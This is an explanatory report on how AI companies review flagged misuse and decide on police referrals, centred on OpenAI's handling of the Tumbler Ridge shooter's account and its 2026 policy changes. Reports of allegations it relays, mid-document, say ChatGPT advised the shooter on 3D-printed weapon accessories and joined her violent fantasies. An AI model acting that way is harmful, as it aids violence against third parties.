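# How AI labs decide whether to act on flagged misuse, and how those decisions could be audited

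## How a misuse flag becomes a human decision

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), use software to scan what users write for signs of misuse, since staff could not read every conversation. When the software finds something suspicious, it raises a flag, an automated signal that a conversation or account may break the company's rules or indicate danger. A person then has to choose whether to drop the matter, warn the user, close the account or tell the police.

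A lab can err by reporting a user to the police or by not reporting one. In 2026 Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police over threats against its chief executive and staff, and he later told a newspaper that he had been joking (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account without telling the police about its owner, who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

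### From flag to outcome

In a second case from Brinsa's account, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a team of people read them because they were so severe, and the company reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faced a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

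The process starts with automated detection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the usual tools: classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), language models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Many classifiers produce a score, and someone at the company has to decide, before any particular case arises, which score triggers a flag. A lower cut-off catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms.

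Next comes triage, a quick first sorting of flags into those to close and those to examine. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for state and local police, describes how to triage reports of threats. Staff first determine whether a report involves an imminent threat to life. If it does, officers respond at once and any fuller assessment waits. If it does not, staff determine whether they can act on the report at all. They may close a report that is a prank or an anonymous threat with no leads. Staff at an AI company also have to determine how urgent a flag is and whether there is anything to examine.

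A reviewer then reads the flagged passage with the rest of the conversation and the account's earlier behaviour, because a novelist, a history student and a person planning an attack may type nearly the same sentence. The reviewer decides what the user was probably doing, whether it broke a rule, and whether to escalate the case to someone with more expertise or authority. OpenAI, for example, escalates only a limited number of cases. The person who receives an escalated case judges how serious the risk is and whether it meets the referral threshold, the written test for reporting a case to an outside body such as the police.

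There are four main outcomes. A closure is a decision to take no further action. A warning tells the user that the company has noticed the activity, and a ban ends the user's access. Warnings and bans are enforcement, meaning action within the company's own service. A referral passes the case outside the company and may lead to police visiting someone's home. Companies can combine these outcomes or escalate from one to the next. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT shows a warning when it detects an attempt to find child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts may lead to longer restrictions, closing the account or a report to the authorities.

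### Breaking a rule and being dangerous

A reviewer who reads a violent conversation has to decide whether the user broke a rule and whether the user is likely to hurt someone. OpenAI's account of its own review correctly joins the two with "and/or", since either can be true without the other.

Many people who break a lab's rules threaten nobody. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty, spam and real-money gambling as well as threats, violence and weapons development. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a reason for a ban. Ban totals are therefore a poor measure of danger. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, according to the January edition of the same page. This nearly eightfold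 rise could come from more abuse, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups, and the totals alone don't show which. Referrals to law enforcement are far fewer. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison.

The opposite case, a dangerous person who breaks no rule, is harder to spot. The Secret Service guide describes a family worried about a man whose boss has fired him. He is increasingly angry, blames the boss for his divorce, and talks of having nothing left to lose, but he has committed no crime. If he typed the same things to a chatbot, a reviewer might struggle to name the rule he had broken. The guide still treats him as someone police should assess, which is why it keeps threat assessment separate from criminal investigation.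 If there has also been a crime, the two run in parallel.

Explicit threats are also a poor guide to who will act. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) examined all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent American, or come close to it, between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. But two-thirds of the whole group had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack, often to friends or family or in a journal. A chatbot that people use as a diary may well receive that kind of writing. Because the study covered only people who attacked or came close, it doesn't show how many harmless people write similar things.

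A ban deals with the rule violation but not with any danger the user poses. It stops the person from using one product, but they still have the same grievance, the same target and any weapon they had before. It may also prevent the company from seeing what they write next. If a reviewer bans a user over a violent conversation and does nothing more, the case is closed without addressing the danger, even though the file will show firm action.

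Companies are badly placed to judge danger by themselves. In the Secret Service model, a full assessment includes a long interview with the person, interviews with relatives, neighbours and employers, checks of criminal and employment records, and sometimes a search. A company reviewer has only the text and the account history. At its best, a referral adds somebody who can talk to the person.

### Why most flags are false

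Consider an invented chatbot with 10 million accounts, 10 of which belong to people who will try to hurt someone. A very good detector might flag 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others. It would then produce 9 true flags and about 10,000 false ones.

The detector has produced 10,000 false positives, which are alarms about harmless accounts, and one false negative, which is a dangerous account that raised no alarm. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real, is 9 divided by 10,009, or about 0.09%. Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are truly dangerous, is one in a million.

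Reviewers then read the flags. If they escalate 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, they pass on about 7 real cases and 100 mistaken ones.

| Group of accounts | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Escalated by reviewers | about 7 | about 100 | about 1 in 15 |
| Closed by reviewers | about 2 | about 9,900 | about 1 in 5,000 |

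The reviewers have done well, raising the share of real cases about seventyfold, but 14 of every 15 people whose cases they escalate are still harmless. Of the 10 dangerous people, the detector missed one and the reviewers cleared about two more.

With 100 dangerous accounts instead of 10, precision at the flagging stage would still be under 1%, but a much higher base rate would change the result. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that monitor language models, describes the base-rate fallacy as the trap in which a seemingly strong detector produces mostly false alarms because the event is rare. To guard against it, *PreAct-Bench* reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. At that rate, about 99 in 100 of the invented detector's flags would be correct. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the base rate behind it.

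Published detectors are less accurate than the invented one. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared its conversation-screening model with rivals at a cut-off where each wrongly flagged no more than 5% of safe items. Its model caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best caught 66.1%. Wrongly flagging 5% of 10 million accounts would produce 500,000 false flags. The comparison with the invented detector is loose, because the test counted harmful requests rather than dangerous people, and because a company could choose a stricter cut-off and catch fewer harmful requests.

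False flags also take up reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 flags in the example would take one person most of a working year. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) uses a simulated company to test whether language models can spot employees who pose a threat. Two models had the same overall score of 0.80, but one escalated three people and the other forty-one. A buyer who looked only at the score would not see how many more escalations staff would have to review with the second model.

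Better detection helps, sometimes a great deal. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer images than the old tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be right. Reviewers at one early partner confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags. These images are a favourable case because the image is itself the offence, whereas a violent message is at most evidence about something that has not happened yet.

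Reviewers can also change their own threshold for escalation. If those in the example escalated 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, they would escalate one or two more real cases and put about 900 more harmless people under closer investigation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what escalation does to a person. A second reading by a specialist takes away some of the user's privacy, and a visit from armed police can do far more harm.

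### Why closures are the hardest decisions to check

Some wrong bans come to light because the user complains. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes an appeal for people the company has acted against, and Anthropic gives banned users a form. A wrong referral may also surface when the person explains things to an officer or a reporter. But when a company wrongly closes a case without acting, nobody appeals, because the user usually doesn't know that anyone read the conversation and a possible victim knows even less. Appeals also don't reveal cases where the company banned a user but should have called the police as well, since no banned user writes in to argue for that.

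Most mistaken decisions to close a flagged case never come to light. A mistake is discovered only if the user does something serious, investigators find the account, and somebody connects it with the old flag. The company's figures don't include people who planned an attack but gave up, or people who hurt somebody in a way that no investigator linked to a chatbot.

Ordinary quality checks also work poorly here. A reviewer who closed all 10,009 flags in the example without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time. The reviewers who found 7 of the 9 real cases were right about 99% of the time, so they would score lower despite doing much better work. An auditor who randomly sampled 500 of the 9,900 closures would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of drawing at least one of the two wrongly closed cases, and would then have to recognise it. The auditor would need to read about 2,900 closures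 for an even chance of drawing one.

When a case closes without an assessment, only the record made at the time remains. In the Secret Service flowchart, staff document, close and keep every such report. They should write down why they closed a case after a first inquiry, and keep even unfounded reports, because a later one may change their view. Brinsa found no public description of what Anthropic does with conversations that fall short of a referral. The company may keep careful notes on them, but outsiders can't tell.

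### The cases ahead

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account but did not judge the danger high enough for a referral, and the outcome of that case is known. The rules that AI companies adopted or described in 2026 show how far they have since spelled out a threshold for referral. U.S. law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, so that field shows what reviewers still have to decide when the company doesn't set the threshold.

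The other cases come from institutions with longer experience of the same problem. Social media platforms have tried second reviews and outside audits at very large scale. The FBI's closure of a tip before the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, is a rare mistaken closure that investigators later examined step by step. Banks sort money-laundering alerts knowing that a government examiner may ask why they did not report one. Hospitals and computer-security teams provide evidence on alert fatigue, in which people respond less when alerts are many and mostly false. That evidence is directly relevant to anyone reading 10,000 flags to find nine.

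## OpenAI's 2025 decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then drove to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. The company had considered telling the police but decided not to.

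Public information about OpenAI's decision not to report the account comes from the company itself (mainly in a letter to the Canadian government), unnamed employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and the people now suing the company. These sources agree on the outline but disagree on who made the decision and against what advice, so it matters where each fact comes from.

### The flag, the review and the ban

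Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent a letter dated 26 February 2026 to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to determine whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral to law enforcement. OpenAI found a violation and shut the account. O'Leary wrote that, from what the company could see at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

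According to OpenAI, its staff considered reporting the user to the police and decided that she had broken a rule but was not dangerous enough to report. The letter leaves out how many people reviewed the account, how much of it they read, whether they disagreed and who made the final decision.

The Wall Street Journal reported some details of the decision from people inside the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Journal's report, Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some of them took the messages as signs of possible real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, gave the same sequence in April and added that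 OpenAI had since confirmed it. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, a news item on a Maryland state website, reports an OpenAI email that confirms at least part of it, acknowledging that the company had considered alerting the Canadian authorities.

Retellings of the Journal's report differ on who made the decision and when the debate took place. According to The Decoder and Mother Jones, managers or leaders decided, but *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the dozen employees debated the matter and decided against a report themselves. Mother Jones also places the debate before the ban, while *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says that after the ban, staff wanted to alert the police. These differences may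 just come from loose summaries. Still, it would be an ordinary review if the colleagues settled the disagreement themselves, but not if managers rejected their advice. The public can't yet tell which happened in June 2025.

### The threshold

OpenAI has described its referral threshold in two ways. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that a report would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter uses "planning" where the spokeswoman said "risk". The letter also refers to risk elsewhere, so this may only be careless drafting. But the difference would matter to a reviewer, because somebody who describes shootings for days without saying where or when shows no planning but may still be a risk. It is also unclear whether reviewers were given either wording.

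OpenAI's decision probably depended mostly on the word "imminent." The attack came eight months after the ban, so if "imminent" means within hours or days, the reviewers were right that the danger was not imminent. The problem is that this finding ended OpenAI's review. The company banned the user and had no further step for someone who was worrying but not about to act. Under the Secret Service's triage, a report with no imminent threat can still lead to a full assessment of the person.

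O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. She said it worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", and that its test now allows for a user who never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the revised protocol, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered the account today.

This concession is important but hard to check. O'Leary made it sixteen days after the shooting and two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, who wanted changes. Anyone who knows how a case ended can easily believe that a better rule would have caught it. The fair test would be for OpenAI to mix the June file with similar ones and give them to reviewers who do not know the outcome.

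If OpenAI revised its criteria before the attack on 10 February, as "several months ago" suggests but does not establish, then for some time it had a rule under which it would have reported this account to the police, and the account was already in its files. Applying the new criteria to accounts banned for violence in the previous year would have brought it up again, but O'Leary's letter does not mention any such review. A company that lowers its reporting threshold is in effect concluding that some of its earlier decisions not to report were wrong, and those users may still be dangerous.

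### The second account

Banning Van Rootselaar did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system to detect people who return after a ban, but according to O'Leary, the company discovered her second account only after she was publicly named as the shooter. It then shared that account with law enforcement. The letter is the only source for these facts, and it does not mention when she opened the account, how long she used it or whether OpenAI's software ever flagged it.

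Mark Follman, the Mother Jones editor who has reported most on the chats, has asked OpenAI that last question, but he told Vennavally-Rao that the company had declined to answer any of his questions about this reporting. If no flag was raised, the detection software and the system for catching returning users failed. If one was, somebody at OpenAI may have made another decision about the same person, closer to the attack, that the company has not disclosed.

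Some evidence suggests the second account held serious material. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a media report that, in the months leading up to the shooting, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. Conversations in those months would mostly have come after the June ban. The claims are allegations, and OpenAI has not published the chats.

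### Disclosure, apology and lawsuits

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, only after the attack. An RCMP spokesman confirmed this, so the public does not have to rely on OpenAI's word for the timing. Ten days after the shooting, the company acknowledged that it had flagged and banned the account the previous June and had not referred it to police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

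In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter in the local newspaper. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The apology confirms that OpenAI made no referral, but it does not show whether staff misapplied their rule or correctly applied a bad one.

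Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed thirty more in early September. According to The New York Times (2026), the plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI should have notified the police when it shut down the account. The September suits also allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack (The Guardian, 2026). This claim is about the product, and it could succeed even if the June decision was reasonable.

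A suit filed in April on behalf of a 12-year-old alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). O'Leary wrote that the company found no credible and imminent planning. Both could be true, because the quoted words may be the name of a software category that would apply to a great many accounts, and the reviewers may then have looked for a plan and not found one. The flag record would show whether the words came from the software.

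British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended referring the account to the RCMP and that the company's leaders, including Altman, refused. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, notes that the province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for this claim.

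The province therefore seems to have no witness of its own on this point. Its version is also stronger than the Journal's, at least as The Decoder summarised it. In that summary, some employees urged a call and "management" said no. The lawsuit alleges that a review team made a recommendation and that Altman was among those who overruled it. Unless the Journal's sources have said more than the summary contains, the province has claimed more than its evidence supports.

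OpenAI's brief statement on the province's suit, which Weichel quotes, calls the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and promises to work with governments and police. In it, the company neither admits nor denies that Altman overruled anyone. In the families' cases, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because many witnesses and records are there and because the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replies that the decision not to report took place in the United States.

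Both sides have a point about where the evidence is. The records of the decision are presumably with OpenAI in San Francisco, and any evidence of what the police would have done with a report is in British Columbia. OpenAI's motions concern where a trial should happen, so a ruling on them may not address who decided what. No court has yet tested any of the allegations.

### What the reviewers could have read

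The June reviewers could see one account. Its contents are the most important information that outsiders lack, and OpenAI has refused the province's request for the chats.

The fullest description of the chats comes from Follman's report of 24 September 2026 in Mother Jones. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the report does not disclose its sources. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. According to Follman, the two accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killings and talk of becoming notorious. The user had uploaded graphic images of self-harm and of violence against others, and had asked for a scenario involving an attack on a college campus. On the day of the shooting,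 she asked at what times school shootings tend to happen.

Most of this description covers both accounts together. The exchanges on the day of the attack clearly come from the second account, and the days of gun violence scenarios that prompted the June review from the first. The rest could come from either. If the images of self-harm and the talk of notoriety were in the first account, the reviewers had much more than violent fiction to consider, and the decision not to refer the case is hard to defend even under a strict threshold. If those things came later, the June file may have looked like a great many others that reviewers rightly leave alone.

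The reviewers also lacked information that the local police had. Officers had gone to the home several times on mental-health calls, most recently in the spring of 2025, and doctors had hospitalised Van Rootselaar under the province's Mental Health Act. She had set fire to her room. Police had also seized guns from the house within the two years before the attack. None of this would appear in her ChatGPT account unless she typed it. She was 17 in June 2025, and O'Leary's letter does not mention whether OpenAI knew her age. The company probably knew roughly where she was, because some staff wanted to report her to the Canadian police.

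### Would a call to the police have prevented the attack?

"One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," British Columbia argues in its complaint. A call might have prevented it, but it is less clear that one probably would have, mainly because of the timing of the shooter's preparations.

That timing comes from an FBI complaint against James Bryant, a Washington State resident whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with conspiracy to murder in a foreign country. *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes the allegations. Bryant and Van Rootselaar met online about three years earlier, lost touch while she was in an institution after the fire, and then spoke daily in the six months before the attack. In August 2025 they discussed possible targets, including shopping centres and a school, and she sent him a map of a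 college in a nearby town. Around then she told him she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and was hiding them in her room for a mass shooting. Prosecutors say the messages in which the two prepared and coordinated the Tumbler Ridge attack itself date from November 2025.

All of this came after the ban. If officers had visited in June, they might have found only a troubled 17-year-old whom they already knew, with no chosen target, accomplice or hidden guns. They might have talked to her and her mother and left.

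However, the complaint is weaker evidence about June than it looks. It covers only what she told Bryant, and she may have had the same intentions when she wasn't writing about them. The account of the safe also depends heavily on Bryant, the defendant, who told officers about the stolen guns, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). No court has tested the complaint's claims.

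The police's history with the household is a second reason to doubt that a report from OpenAI would have changed much. They already knew about the fire, the hospital stays and the self-harm, which most people would find more alarming than violent text typed to a chatbot. They had also taken guns out of the house, but the guns were returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them.

Accounts conflict on how much the returned guns mattered. *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the FBI's complaint includes chats in which the shooter spoke of using an SKS, a semi-automatic rifle, that police had confiscated and returned. In November, a further court filing claimed that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the shooting, according to Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in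 Tumbler Ridge* (2026). But three days after the attack, an RCMP deputy commissioner said police had never seized the main weapon or the shotgun found at the home. Canada's public safety minister has refused to name the guns, so the conflict remains unresolved.

However, a referral would have combined information that no one had in full. The police knew the household, and OpenAI knew that someone in it had spent days describing shootings. A report in June 2025 would have reached officers within months of their last visit to the house. It would also have been relevant to whether the seized guns should be returned. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the family got the guns back only about a month before the shooting. If so, the petition was probably decided after June, and whoever decided it did not know about the chats.

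During a visit, officers might also have talked with the mother about who could open the safe, two months before her daughter allegedly emptied part of it. Van Rootselaar sent Bryant photographs in 2025, and a retired RCMP weapons officer recognised in them a submachine-gun that Canada had banned the year before. Officers who saw such a gun in the house would have had good reason to ask about it.

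Suppose that a call to the police prevents the attack only if they follow it up, find cause for concern, and take a concrete step, such as keeping guns out of the house, that still holds eight months later. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of being met, an invented figure, the call prevents the attack about 24% of the time. Prevention is then possible but much less certain than the province claims in its complaint. A 24% chance is still a very large benefit from one call, if the call concerns the right person.

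OpenAI could not know that it did. In the invented chatbot of the previous section, one escalated case in 15 was real. At that rate, and with a 24% chance of success in each real case, the police would make about 60 visits to prevent one attack. That might be justified if the visits were conversations at the door, but not if they were armed entries into the homes of mostly harmless people, some of them ill. The Tumbler Ridge case cannot settle where the threshold belongs, because it is a single case that came to light only because it ended in an attack.

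A later call to police would have had a better chance of working than one in June. If the FBI is right, by the autumn of 2025 there were stolen guns in a bedroom and a list of possible targets, which officers could have found. Whether OpenAI had a chance to make that call depends on what was in the second account and whether anyone looked at it. The lawsuits and the press have concentrated on June, but the more serious failure may have come afterwards.

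Someone besides OpenAI could also have warned the police. The FBI alleges that Bryant told Van Rootselaar in the last days that she did not have to go through with it, then helped test the livestream and told nobody. This has little bearing on whether OpenAI's decision was sound, because a company reviewing a conversation cannot know whether anyone else will report it and should assume that no one will.

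### What a record of the decision would have to contain

OpenAI may well hold notes that answer some of the disputed questions. They would need to date from June 2025, because anything written after the shooting would reflect what people knew by then. The table lists what the notes would have to include.

| Disputed point | Current state of the evidence | Entry that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
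| What the software flagged | A plaintiff alleges a flag for "planning"; O’Leary mentions only a policy violation | The category and score, and the messages that triggered the flag |
| What the reviewers saw | Follman describes the two accounts largely together | A dated list of the messages and images each reviewer opened, and what they knew of the user's age, name and location |
| Which test they applied | "Risk" in one OpenAI statement, "planning" in another | The wording in force that day, with a written answer on credibility and another on imminence |
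| What staff advised | Some urged a call, in the Journal's version; the team recommended one, in the province's | Each person's recommendation, entered before the final decision |
| Who decided | Staff, "management" or Altman, depending on the account | The decider's name and role, the reasons for rejecting any advice, and a list of everyone who saw the case |
| When the debate took place | Before the ban or after it | Times for the flag, each review, the ban and the decision not to refer |
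| What happened with the second account | OpenAI found it after the shooter's name was public | Its opening date, any flags and what reviewers did about them, and why the system failed to link it to the ban |
| Whether the revised criteria would have led to a referral | O’Leary wrote that they would | The date of the revision, and the result of a re-review by people who did not know the outcome |

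The individual recommendations matter most, and a busy team is most likely to skip them. A file that contains only the final decision looks the same whether twelve people agreed or seven wanted to call the police and a manager refused. The province alleges that Altman took part, and a note that omits his name would not disprove it, since people can give instructions in a meeting or by telephone. But if reviewers had to list everyone who saw the case before closing it, a false entry would at least be a deliberate act.

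OpenAI's records could not show whether a call to the RCMP would have worked. Investigators would need the RCMP's own files, including reports of its mental-health visits to the household, the date and grounds for returning the seized guns, and records of how officers in that detachment had handled similar tips.

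## How AI companies decide to contact police in 2026

In April 2026, two months after the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI explained publicly how a flagged conversation can lead to a call to the police. Anthropic also reports users to the police, and journalists have followed several of its cases, but the company has published much less about how it decides.

### OpenAI's process

OpenAI says the reviewers who read flagged conversations have limited access to user data. They can dismiss a case that seems low risk or "deprioritize" it. A deprioritized case could stay in a queue without anyone ever deciding to close it.

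When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate it more deeply and assess the overall risk "using structured criteria". This normally means that every assessor must consider a fixed list of factors, such as access to weapons or a grievance against a particular person, but OpenAI did not include its list. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

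OpenAI lets users appeal bans but mentions no way to contest a referral to police. By the time a user won an appeal, the police would already have the information.

The April description also leaves out who makes the final decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people still dispute whether managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police. Under the April process, managers could overrule staff without skipping a step. The outside experts are a real addition, but they advise only on cases that somebody at OpenAI already considers difficult, so they would not see a case that a reviewer confidently but wrongly dismissed.

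### How the test changed

OpenAI published an earlier version of its test in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), two months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account. The table compares that version with the one from April 2026.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
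| OpenAI's response | It "may refer" the case to police | It notifies police |
| User never mentions a target, means or timing | Not addressed | Referral still possible |
| User at risk of harming only themselves | No police referral | Crisis resources, and possible alerts to parents of teenagers |

The most important change for an audit is that OpenAI's policy now says the company notifies the police, where it previously said it "may refer" cases to them. A reviewer who found an imminent threat and made no referral would now breach the policy, whereas the old wording allowed this.

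The word "imminent" appears in both versions of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI relaxed only the evidence it needs to conclude that violence is close. But O'Leary wrote that the revised rules would have led to a referral in June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack. For that to be true, either OpenAI now reads "imminent" loosely enough to cover a danger many months away, or its reviewers would have wrongly thought an attack was close. A reviewer who took the word literally could still decide not to refer the same account today.

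OpenAI has treated self-harm separately from threats to others. In August 2025 it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. By October, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) allowed for sharing information that parents or emergency responders would need to protect a teenager. The separation is sensible for most users, since most people who think about suicide threaten nobody else, but it works less well for potential attackers. Mother Jones describes suicidality as a core factor in many mass shootings, so if one team handles talk of suicide and another handles talk of violence, each may see only some of the same person's warning signs.

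### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, or a little over two a day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in the spring, according to Mother Jones, so the company reported roughly one user in four million that quarter.

The number is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish how many conversations its software flagged, how many of those a person read, how many cases staff escalated, or how many they closed without a referral. Rijo notes that OpenAI also did not say which countries and agencies received the reports, how many reports concerned a threat to a specific person, or how many led to arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company gave no count of banned or paused accounts.

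Two hundred referrals could therefore come from a process that finds most dangerous users or from one that misses nearly all of them. The most useful missing figure is the number of escalated cases that staff closed without a referral, because a slightly lower threshold would have changed those decisions.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. According to Rijo's summary, one was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues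 that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

His detention began around 20 June, 54 days before 13 August, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began. The case can still illustrate what a referral can do, but it provides no evidence about the 200.

The lawyer's complaint suggests that a referral should include both sides of the conversation. A violent sentence may mean something different if the chatbot had been steering a story toward violence than if the user volunteered it, and an officer who receives only the user's messages can't tell which happened.

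The Brazilian case also partly answers whether OpenAI would contact police where the user lives or where the company has its headquarters, a question heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raised when OpenAI first described its policy. In this case, OpenAI went through the FBI. Each extra agency takes time, which is a serious drawback if the company refers only cases in which it thinks violence is close.

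OpenAI's other example was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes what may be the same case, in which a man typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Police acted in both of OpenAI's examples. An example of a referral that police looked into and dropped would be at least as informative.

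OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data. Between January and June 2026, governments made 620 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. The page does not count reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. OpenAI volunteered about seven times as many cases in one quarter as governments had raised through emergency requests in the previous half-year, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ. OpenAI itself now seems to initiate most police involvement in urgent cases.

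OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company says it will explain how its systems detect, investigate and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". It has not committed to reporting any particular statistic. If the report contains another referral total and a few successful cases, readers will learn little new.

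### Steps short of the police

The October announcement also included milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after this happens several times. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

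Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her. If the alert had existed then and her mother had linked their accounts, her mother would have learned of the ban without anyone calling the police. But parents have to link the accounts in advance, and the teenager has to agree, so the families who most need the alert may be the least likely to have it.

These measures give reviewers a way to respond to worrying cases that fall below the referral threshold. Like a ban, they could also push a user to another company's chatbot, and that company would not have the user's history. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the June 2025 ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties. An automatic pause could serve the same purpose if nobody reads the conversations that triggered it.

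### The promised re-review of old cases

In a video call in early March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Sam Altman to apply OpenAI's new criteria to old cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that, according to Solomon, Altman agreed that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and notify the RCMP of any that met the new criteria.

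Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and that Altman had told him the work was already under way. The company would not comment, and it has not confirmed the re-review. Its spokesperson told BetaKit that it was strengthening its referral criteria but did not address the re-review. Rijo and Bot Mutiny both went through the October announcement, and neither reports a result from the re-review.

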